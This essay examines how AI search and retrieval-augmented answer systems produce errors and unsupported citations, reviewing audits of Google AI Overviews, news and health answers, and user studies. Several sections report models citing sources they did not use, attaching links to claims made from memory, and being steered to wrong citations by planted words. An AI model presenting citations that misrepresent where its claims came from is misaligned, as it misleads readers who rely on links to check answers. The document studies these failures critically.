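**Reading the query** is hard because a question can contain a false assumption. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* gives the example of asking "Did you stop smoking?" of someone who never smoked. Answering either "yes" or "no" concedes that the person used to smoke. Linguists call it presupposition accommodation when someone accepts such an assumption to keep the conversation going. Google's software likewise answered the query about India's ugliest language without challenging its assumption. According to The Quint's *‘Ugliest Language in India’*, the box repeated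 the question before answering it. Google apologised and changed the result. It explained that the way people describe things online "can yield surprising results to specific queries", as quoted in The National's *Google apologises for search result calling Kannada the ugliest language in India* (2021). That's true, and retrieval can make the problem worse, because a loaded question tends to match pages that share its assumption.

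The same incident shows a weakness in **choosing pages**. In *Insult to Kannada shows Google AI in a poor light* (Joseph, 2021), the technology entrepreneur Hari Prasad Nadig says he would expect such an answer to draw on several sources, at least one or two of them credible. A page may also be false, sometimes because someone planted it. But the most common problem may be a good page on the right subject that doesn't contain the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) uses the question of which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A page explaining that a mistyped address can cause a 404 error is highly relevant, but the system needs one that mentions CERN, the European physics laboratory.

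*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text "sufficient" if it contains enough information for a definite answer. In one standard test set, 55% of the sampled questions came with insufficient text. Ideally a model would decline to answer these, but models declined fewer questions overall when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Many of the extra answers were right, which is the point of retrieval. But Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave wrong answers to 10% of questions when it had no documents and to 66% when it had insufficient ones. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may well be better at declining.

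Extracting a passage can reverse its meaning. In October 2021 a Twitter user posted pictures of Google's summary of what to do when someone has a seizure and the University of Utah page it came from. The page had a bulleted list headed "Do not:", but Google's software turned the list into a paragraph and dropped the heading, so the prohibited actions appeared as instructions. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* notes that a careful reader might have become suspicious at a remark about tooth and jaw injuries, but people dealing with a seizure don't read carefully. The university apparently solved the problem itself by replacing the list with a link to a short video.

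No language model wrote the summary, and every word of it came from a reputable page. Retrieval-augmented systems run a similar risk because they often cut pages into chunks before searching them. In one 2026 experiment the chunks were about 100 tokens long, or roughly 75 words. A heading, a date or a "do not" can easily end up in the chunk before the text it applies to.

### What can go wrong as it writes

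**Merging** passages can produce a falsehood from true statements. Joren and colleagues imagine a user who asks what sport Mia plays. One passage says that Mia from New York plays basketball, and another says that Mia from California plays volleyball. A good answer would mention both women or ask which one the user means. A bad one would say that Mia plays basketball and volleyball, with a link for each sport. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this "entity conflation", and it can happen to companies as well as to people. Checking the claims one at a time won't reveal the error, because each link supports its half of the sentence. The reader has to notice that the pages are about different people.

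**Writing** adds errors even when the passages are good. Joren and colleagues found that models answered a substantial number of questions wrongly even when the text they were given was sufficient, sometimes because they failed to combine facts or do a sum. A model can also state something far more firmly than its sources do, and courts have begun to treat the result as a new statement by the company. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Munich court held in June 2026 that AI Overviews are Google's own words. According to Slashdot's *German Court Holds Google Liable For False AI Overview Answers*, the overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams. They opened with lines such as "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices", then listed red flags. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the sources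 for themselves.

The model may also ignore the passages and write from memory. To detect this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, it was using its memory rather than the passages. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. Within one model family, the rate rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest.

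It's easy to read too much into these figures, because the models that relied on memory gave the true date and the page was wrong. For the largest model in that family, the rate was 8.5% when the planted date was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off, so some of this "failure" looks like reasonable suspicion of a bad source. In about a quarter of all cases, the same model reported both dates and objected that the passage seemed wrong, which is what one would want. Those cases were counted separately. Commercial models are much larger, and neither trend can be assumed to continue in a straight line.

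The real fault is that models attach citations to claims they make from memory. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters did this for 89% to 100% of such claims, about the same rate as for claims from the passages. None of the text cited for the claims from memory contained the date in the answer. A reader couldn't tell the two kinds of claim apart without opening the link.

In post-rationalisation, a model answers first and then finds something to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates this with the capital of Germany. A model with the answer in its parameters writes "Berlin" and then searches the documents for a match. If it cites a document that says Berlin is the capital, the citation is correct, even though the document played no part in the answer. But the model may also cite a document that mentions Berlin without saying it is the capital.

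Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a few planted words can make a model cite the wrong source. Their model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words for 9% to 15% of claims, compared with 3% on a set based on other web pages. Ordinary pages don't contain words planted this way, so these figures don't estimate how many citations are wrong in normal use. They suggest that the model often picks its citations by matching words.

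If a cited page supports the claim, the answer is grounded, even if the model didn't use the page to produce it. Abbas and colleagues would object that a page chosen because it agrees with the answer is weak evidence for it. That's fair as a point about the model's evidence, but the reader still gets to see an independent page that says the same thing. The danger is that a model in the habit of choosing pages to match its answers also provides a link when no page supports the claim, and that link looks just as credible.

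### How small error rates compound

The table below gives each stage a success rate. The rates are invented, and the last column multiplies them together.

| Stage | Example of a failure | Invented success rate | Still right after this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the query | Accepting that there is an ugliest language | 99% | 99% |
| Choosing pages | A relevant page without the answer | 95% | 94% |
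| Extracting | Losing "Do not" | 98% | 92% |
| Merging | Two Mias become one | 98% | 90% |
| Writing | Going beyond the passages | 97% | 88% |
| Attaching citations | Linking the cartoon | 95% | 83% |

No stage fails more than once in 20 times, but 17 answers in 100 still go wrong at some stage. Answers with more claims go wrong more often. If an answer makes five claims, and the system reads the query and chooses pages once but repeats the other four stages for each claim, the chance that all five are right and properly cited is 0.99 × 0.95 × (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95)⁵, or about 51%. For a single claim to pass all six stages without error 99% of the time, each stage could fail only about once in 600 times.

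The multiplication is approximate, because failures are not fully independent and later stages sometimes repair them. In tests by Joren and colleagues, leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the retrieved text was insufficient, through memory, inference or luck. Failures can also cluster, since a vague query leads to poor pages, and poor pages make guessing more likely. The table still shows why improving a single stage can be disappointing, since raising page choice from 95% to 99% lifts the final figure only from 83% to 87%.

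### What the remedies achieve

Declining to answer has the largest effect in these studies. From o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 49 percentage points and right answers by only 2. The models differ in other ways, so abstention may not explain the whole change. But the newer model gave no answer more than half the time. That might be acceptable in a search engine that can show links instead, but much less so in a chatbot that has nothing else to show.

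Training a model to decline to answer is not straightforward. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 3, a small open model, on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer. This training could make the model decline more often but also give fewer correct answers, and the retrained models still made things up more often than they declined.

The same group had more success with a separate check on whether the retrieved text is sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro read 115 questions with their passages and agreed with human experts 93% of the time about which passages were sufficient. Refusing whenever the text is insufficient would lose the answers that models get right anyway. The group therefore combined the check, run on a cheaper model, with the answering model's own estimate of its confidence, and had the system decline to answer when the combined score fell below a threshold. Among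 the questions the system answered, the share it got right was 2% to 10% higher than with confidence alone. For Gemini on one set of questions, the gain was just over 5% when the system answered about 70% of them. For Gemma on the hardest set, there was no gain. The open models' confidence estimates also took a lot of computation, since the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether the answer was right.

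A second program can check an answer by comparing each sentence with the page it cites, but in tests by Abbas and colleagues, the standard kind of checker did no better than chance at spotting claims the model had made from memory. When restricted to the cited passage, it ranked a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages 53% of the time, where chance would be 50%. On average, it rated the claims from memory as better supported, although the cited passage always contained a different date from the one claimed.

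Abbas and colleagues conclude that checking whether a page supports a claim cannot reveal where the claim came from. In normal use that must be right, because when the page agrees with the model's memory, it supports the claim whichever of the two the model used. But in their experiment the page contradicted the claim, and a plain text search for the date would have caught all 35 cases in the model they examined most closely. So the result also shows that these particular checkers are bad at noticing a wrong year, which better checkers might fix.

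The best detector tested compares the probability of the disputed word with and without the passages, and it averaged 0.79. That is too weak to act on when most claims are fine. Suppose that 80 claims in 1,000 come from the model's memory rather than the passages, and that a detector of about this quality catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 25% of the rest. It would flag 56 claims correctly and 230 wrongly, so about four warnings in five would be false alarms, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

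Developers increasingly train search models by rewarding correct final answers, but this may not make the models' citations more accurate. Khan and Bhuyan compared three models trained this way with the model they all started from, giving each the same five passages per question. The trained models were no harder to mislead with planted words, and one was slightly easier. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a big improvement but not a small one. It also didn't let the models run their own searches, as they had been trained to do. Khan and Bhuyan propose rewarding accurate citation directly, since a model rewarded only for the right answer gets the same reward whether or not it cites the right source.

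## How often are the answers wrong or unsupported?

Published error rates for AI search range from under 10% to over 90%, partly because auditors have measured different things. They may check whether a claim is true, whether the cited page supports it, or whether the citation points to the page the information came from. Readers can easily mistake a figure for one of these for another.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) includes an overview that said Ryan Coogler had won his first Oscar, for the original screenplay of *Sinners*, and a cited page confirmed it. The first row of this table describes that kind of answer, and the other rows are invented variations.

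| Claim and link | True? | Does the page support it? | Right source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was his first Oscar, with a link to the news report the answer drew on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It was his first Oscar, with a link to an article about the nominations | Yes | No | No |
| It was his first Oscar, with a link to a copy of the report on another site | Yes | Yes | No |
| It was his second Oscar, with a link to the blog that made this mistake | No | Yes | Yes |

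Readers who never click on links mainly need the claim to be true, while readers who want to check it also need a page that supports it. Citing the right source matters most to the publisher that did the reporting and to readers who judge a claim by who made it.

### Does the link lead to the right source?

In early 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight tools could identify news articles from excerpts. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, they chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave each tool (ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini) an excerpt from every article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

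The researchers graded an answer "completely correct" only if all four items were right. They had separate grades for answers that were correct but incomplete, partly wrong or completely wrong, and for refusals. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025), the tools got more than 60% of the queries partly or completely wrong. Perplexity's error rate was 37% and Grok's was 94%.

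Many of the web addresses didn't exist. TechStory reports that 154 of 200 citations from Grok-3 led to broken links. Other links went to copies of the article on sites such as Yahoo News, even when the publisher had a licensing agreement with the AI company. TechSpot reports that the paid Perplexity Pro and Grok-3 gave slightly more correct answers than the free Perplexity and Grok-2, but also had significantly higher error rates. Correct and incorrect answers can both become more common only if a tool declines fewer questions.

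An unusual strength of the test is its comparison with ordinary search. The researchers used only excerpts for which Google listed the original article in its first three results, so anyone who pasted the same text into Google would have found it. But this selection also favors Google, because it excludes excerpts Google couldn't trace, and so the test doesn't measure how often Google fails. Also, few people use AI search to identify a paragraph they already have.

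The figures are also from early 2025, and broken links may now be much less common, at least in Google's product. When Xu and colleagues tried to download pages that AI Overviews cited in spring 2026, they got text from more than 99% of them. They left out social media sites, and AI Overviews weren't among the eight tools in the Tow Center test, so comparing the two results doesn't measure improvement. The newer result does suggest that links in AI Overviews nearly always work, but it doesn't show whether the linked pages support what the Overviews say.

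### Does the page support the claim?

The best-known early audit is *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, which Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang of Stanford published in 2023. They had people check answers from four products, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they were attached to. The models behind those products are long out of date, so the figures are of historical interest.

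Xu and colleagues quote a company document in which Google says that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model works from pages that the search engine has found. To test this, they ran 55,393 trending queries through Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026. About half were on sport. Google returned an AI Overview for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. Marketing firms reported a much higher rate for July, 43% to 48%, probably because more than nine in ten of the trending queries weren't questions. Google returned an AI Overview for 64.7% of the queries that were questions.

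The researchers then had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into single facts and look for each fact in the full text of every page the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% were unsupported, and these were of three kinds:

- For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the fact. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of its sources named.
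- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. An overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other, for example about whether a film came out in 2023 or 2024.

Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts overstated how well the claim was supported.

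The 11% figure may still be too high, because the researchers didn't collect pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, so the true rate is probably between 5.3% and 11%.

It's tempting to turn the rate for single claims into a rate for whole answers. If 11% of claims are unsupported and each one fails independently of the others, the chance that a ten-claim answer contains at least one is

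1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

or about 69%. The overviews in the study averaged about 13 claims. By the same arithmetic, only about 22% of them should have been fully supported, but Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% were. Some of the gap arises because overviews vary in length and short ones have fewer chances to fail. The rest suggests that unsupported claims cluster. The claims in an overview depend on the same few pages, so when those pages are out of date or don't quite cover the subject, several claims are likely to fail together.

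Clustering concentrates unsupported claims in fewer answers without changing their average number, which is 1.1 in every ten claims. In 205 overviews fewer than half of the claims had support, and in 64 none did. If a reader checks one claim and it is supported, the reader therefore has some reason to trust the rest of that answer, and if it is unsupported, the reader should suspect the others.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Google takes weather forecasts from a live feed, and the researchers often fetched the cited page hours or days later, when the forecast had changed. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which includes many weather queries, counted as supported, though Google may have reported the forecasts correctly. The share of claims that a cited page contradicted, 2.7%, is a closer estimate of how many were false. But the cited page may itself be wrong, and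 some of the claims that no cited page mentioned are presumably false too.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Other audits of AI Overviews have found much less support for the claims in them. At the request of the New York Times, Oumi, a company that makes software for building AI models, tested AI Overviews on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. According to The Decoder, the test covered 4,326 searches in two rounds, one in October 2025 and one in February 2026, after Google had switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. In the February round, 67% of claims had support.

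Between the rounds, the share of overviews with the right answer rose from 85% to 91%. The share of right answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, as The Decoder reports. In February, only 39% of overviews were both right and fully supported. Whether the product improved therefore depends on which measure is used.

For health questions, the estimated share of supported statements is even lower. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 questions between September 16 and 18, 2026, and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements that could be checked. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the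 child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended.

The three studies checked different things against different texts:

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending queries, half on sport | Hard factual questions | Health questions, often long |
| What was checked | Single facts | Sentences | Statements, about seven per overview |
| Text it had to match | Full text of every page the overview cited | The passages that the links pointed to | The pages cited for the statement |
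| Share supported | 89% | 67% | 57% |

Scoring whole sentences gives a lower support rate than scoring individual facts, because a sentence often contains several facts and fails if one of them lacks support. If each fact has an 89% chance of being supported, a sentence with three facts has a chance of 0.89³, or about 70%. That is close to Oumi's 67%, so much of the difference between 89% and 67% could come from counting sentences instead of facts. Oumi also compared each sentence only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so support elsewhere on the page didn't count. This test is strict, but it matches what a reader sees after clicking a link and looking at the highlighted text.

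This doesn't explain everything. Health was the best category in the study by Xu and colleagues, with 94.8% of claims supported. Their sample had only 74 overviews on health, all answering trending searches, whereas half of the questions that Agnoli and colleagues used had more than 30 words. Support also fell somewhat with complexity, from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most complex, before correcting for the grader's mistakes.

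All three studies used programs to do the grading, and these programs make mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a public model from Oumi that compares statements with documents. In a sample of 100 statements, HallOumi found support for 54, while human checkers found support for 67. The researchers therefore raised their overall estimate of the share of supported statements from 47.1% to 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Oumi used a newer, unreleased version of the model in its study. It reports almost no mistakes in a hand check, but the check covered only 25 accurate overviews, and Oumi has a commercial interest in showing that its product works. I would not put much weight on the exact percentages from either study.

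### Is the answer true?

Oumi's figure of 91% covers only the answer to the question asked, because its grader, another language model, didn't check the other facts in the overview. Google replied that the study had "serious holes". By Oumi's account, a spokesperson objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for and that some of its official answers are wrong. Google prefers its own version, which has about a quarter of the questions and corrected answers. Oumi points out that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions differ by at most about three percentage points, so bad official answers probably explain only part of the 9% error rate. Google's objection that the questions are unlike real searches is stronger, because OpenAI designed them to be difficult, and a system that gets 9% of them wrong should do better on everyday queries.

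Search Engine Land notes that Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year and that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. Five trillion a year is about 570 million an hour, and the study's 9% error rate would make 51 million of those wrong if every search produced an AI Overview. If 45% do, the figure drops to about 23 million, and even that is right only if the average query is as hard as a SimpleQA question. The real number is probably lower, but even a 1% error rate would mean more than 2 million wrong answers an hour.

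*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann et al., 2026) tested three models, with and without web search, on more realistic questions. The 3,077 queries came from real conversations with chatbots, on subjects such as health, money and law. For the 1,162 queries that had a factual answer, a program called Loki split each response into claims, searched Google for evidence and judged whether each claim was true. A score of 1 would mean that Loki judged every claim true.

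| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 |

Ceron and colleagues had expected search to make the answers more accurate, but only Gemini's gain was statistically significant. Claude's score fell, and because the researchers tested only for improvement, we don't know whether the fall was more than chance. They speculate that small models like Flash-Lite may gain more from reading web pages. That would make sense, since a model that already answers most questions correctly has little to gain from searching and can still repeat errors from a bad page.

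Loki's verdicts depend on what a Google search turns up, so a true but obscure claim could fail. They also depend on the judgment of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller relative of one of the models tested. The scores leave out the 60% of information-seeking queries that ask for comparison, advice or interpretation, for which a correct answer is harder to define. All three models date from early 2026, so the scores may understate how well the newest models would do.

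### News

News is a hard test for a language model because the facts change after its training ends. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest international audits of AI answers about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put a common set of 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, using 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and the separation of fact from opinion.

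In the EBU–BBC study, 45% of the answers had a significant issue. The most common fault was sourcing, with significant issues in 31% of answers, including some that gave no source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* presents the 45% as a claim about truth, although that figure also counts sourcing problems. Gemini raised the average, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants combined.

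When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute, Gemini based its answer on a Radio France comedy segment, presented the jokes as reporting and altered a quotation. Its link for the segment led instead to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information. The share of answers with significant issues other than sourcing varied widely by question. Journalists found such issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, a toll that kept changing.

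Two features of the study probably raised the figures. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Users rarely ask for this, and it gave the assistants another way to fail. The graders also worked for organizations that compete with the assistants for readers and want stricter regulation. But journalists are well placed to notice when their work is misquoted, and humans did all the grading.

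The assistants have changed a great deal since then. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% to 37% between its first study and this one. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), Advanced Television's report on a United Nations event, still cited the 45% figure in July 2026. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have appeared.

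A newer test gives some idea of how 2026 models handle news. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of answers contained at least one factual error, such as a wrong date or number. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the test had more than 3,100 questions and that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained an error. Forum AI graded the answers with machine judges that it had calibrated against human experts.

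These rates count an answer as wrong if anything in it is wrong, which makes them look very high next to the WildSEEK scores. If an answer makes ten claims, an error rate of 1% per claim would produce at least one error about 10% of the time, and a rate of 5% about 40% of the time. ChatGPT's 9% and Claude's 41% could therefore reflect a difference of only four percentage points per claim. A model that writes longer answers will also do worse on this measure, even if each sentence is just as reliable.

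Some tests are designed to provoke errors. NewsGuard (2025), which rates news sites, asks chatbots about false claims that are already circulating. In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated these claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. This is a useful warning about how chatbots handle controversial news, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary answers are false.

At the other extreme, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started asking chatbots the same everyday questions daily for weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions, and people graded the answers. Many were reliable, and no model repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Typical mistakes were presenting outdated figures as current and giving a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. The wording gave no sign of these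 errors, and someone who relied on such an answer to claim a benefit could lose money.

### Health

Agnoli and colleagues also checked whether the health answers were correct. Their questions came from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published along with physicians' criteria for a good reply. A reply might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. In a sample of 3,000 judgments, it agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with one another.

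The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for leaving something out and 11% for saying something wrong, so the accuracy score isn't the percentage of statements that were true. The completeness score is low partly because a short summary can hardly include everything a physician would mention. But omissions can matter a great deal in medicine. An earlier audit of questions about pregnancy and baby care, which Agnoli and colleagues cite, found that the vast majority of AI Overviews left out basic medical safeguards.

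For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named at least one false or potentially harmful claim to avoid. The most worrying result is that 22.2% of the overviews for these questions made such a claim. In one example, the claim to avoid was that blood tests every two weeks would be enough for a drug that can become toxic within days. Physicians wrote these criteria where they expected mistakes, so the figure doesn't apply to all health searches. The overviews did better on the 413 questions that called for urgent care, where 94.9% said so with appropriate urgency and about 21 did not.

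Accuracy, measured by clinical score, had no relation to whether the cited pages supported the answer (the correlation was 0.01). Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them, 40.4% against 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write mostly from memory, that it may compose an answer and then look for pages that match, or that the pages themselves may be out of date. Noise in the two machine graders would also weaken any real relation. Whatever the reason, a user can't treat links as a sign that a health answer is correct. Links were also missing more often on high-risk questions, where people most need to check the answer. On those questions, 17.6% of overviews cited nothing, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

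The questions were longer than most Google searches, but the main results held when the researchers kept only single questions of 44 words or fewer. They recommend that Google turn off AI Overviews for questions that are too complex or risky. That would prevent some harmful answers, but whether people would be better off depends on what they would read instead.

### Compared with what?

None of the audits of AI Overviews measured how often ordinary search results would have misled the same people. Measuring this would require giving the same questions to people who had only a list of links and grading their answers. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a 9% error rate is better or worse than that of ordinary search. A single web page would also lose many points for completeness under the HealthBench criteria, and people who search for obscure facts often give up or pick the wrong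 page. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) is one of the few direct comparisons. It reports that chatbots passed on fewer propaganda falsehoods than search engines did, while the summaries above search results fared worse.

Researchers have compared the quality of the sources, which is easier than checking the answers. Xu and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several ratings of news sites, on which Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook about 0.41. The sites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary links on the same results page. Part of the reason is that half of the ordinary links went to social media and similar sites, compared with 14% of the citations. Earlier research found that AI Overviews cited less credible sites than ordinary search did, but its categories were too broad to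 separate a careful newspaper from a partisan one.

AI Overviews cite better sites than the results page as a whole, but not better ones than the top few links, which get most of the clicks. The first three links averaged 0.753, against 0.736 for the citations in the same searches, and the first five were also very slightly ahead. The scale covers only about 60% of the cited pages. Agnoli and colleagues got a similar result for health. The top five links scored slightly higher than the cited pages on four of six measures of credibility, and the overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline.

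Better sources might not make the answers much more faithful, either. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely independent of the share of supported claims. For example, an overview can cite Reuters for a claim that Reuters didn't report.

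## Do people notice the errors, and do they learn less than from links?

The audits graded answers that nobody was relying on. To find out how errors affect people, researchers have to randomly assign them to AI search or a search engine and compare the results, as several groups have now done. Their findings look contradictory unless four outcomes are considered separately: whether people made the right decision, whether they trusted correct answers more than wrong ones, whether they checked the sources, and what they knew afterwards.

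### Right and wrong decisions

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) recruited 90 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants were asked to imagine running a delivery business and to make five choices, each between two SUVs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a correct answer. One group used a search engine based on Bing, and the other used a tool based on GPT-3.5, which answered without searching the web and couldn't hold a conversation.

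On the first four choices, the groups did about equally well, with 95% correct for the tool and 92% for the search engine. But the tool's users took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for search engine users. They also rated the experience higher, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.1.

The fifth choice was designed to draw out an error. It included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. Of the people with the search engine, 93% still chose correctly. Of the 51 with the tool, only 47% did, and their success depended entirely on what the tool told them. Among the 30 who asked a single question, the seven who got a right answer chose correctly and the 23 who got a wrong answer chose wrongly. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was oddly small for such a large vehicle.

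Whether the time saved is worth the extra mistakes depends on how often choices like the fifth come up and how much harm a mistake does. If one choice in ten were like that and the groups were equally accurate on the rest, the tool would save about three hours over 100 choices and cause four or five extra mistakes. Most people would accept that when comparing cargo space, but not when looking up drug doses.

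In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), the Oxford researchers Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used any source they liked, usually a search engine. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, no better than those who chose their own sources.

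Most of that knowledge didn't reach the users. People left out details the model needed and didn't always take up its correct suggestions. Bender's friend with the wrong medical plan had a similar problem. The trial also shows why a model's score on a medical exam is a poor guide to how well its users will do.

The evidence favors links over written answers for accuracy when the model is wrong, and favors neither when it is right. People are clearly faster with written answers.

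### Does trust follow correctness?

People could use an unreliable system safely if they trusted it only when it was right. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested what makes people trust an answer. They saved the text of real AI Overviews for nine queries, on subjects such as gun control and how often adults need vaccines, and showed it to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Some participants saw the text presented as AI-generated, and others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was.

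The AI label made people trust the text less. Adding references and links made them trust it more, and broken or invented links increased trust as much as valid ones. Participants in a survey like this had no particular reason to investigate, and someone with a sick child might check more carefully. But the result counts against the idea that citations let users judge answers for themselves.

The 120 new participants in the second SUV experiment were just as insensitive to errors. Spatharioti and colleagues examined 19 people who typed the whole comparison into their first query on two successive choices. All 19 got a right answer the first time and a wrong one the second time. Two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question each time, so the wrong answer caused no extra suspicion. Other participants noticed the problem much more often when the tool marked doubtful figures in color.

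On noticing errors, the evidence so far favors neither links nor language models. The search engine's users got the 4Runner right because the web pages had the right number, so they never had to reject a false page. A fair test would plant the same error in one of the search results and count how many people believed it, and neither experiment did this.

Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official voter guide for California's November 2024 referendums, and compared it with a digital version of the guide. Voters who used the chatbot did better on in-depth questions and were less overconfident about what they knew. But the study didn't compare the chatbot with a search engine, and the chatbot worked from a single vetted source, which Google doesn't have for most questions.

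### Do people check?

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users opened the links in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits, based on browsing data from 900 American adults. That doesn't show whether the overview stopped them from reading or they had never intended to. Two field experiments in 2026 tested this by changing Google for real users.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension and searched as usual for two weeks in January and February. For 374 of them, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as it was. In both groups, more than 95% either noticed no change or weren't sure. People without the overviews opened considerably more websites, so on this outcome the evidence favors links.

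People given only a list of links often have to open a page to get an answer, so their extra visits weren't necessarily attempts to check one. Someone who has read an overview may open a page to verify it. The extra visits gave people a chance to see who was making a claim and what else the page said, but nobody has measured how often this led them to reject something false.

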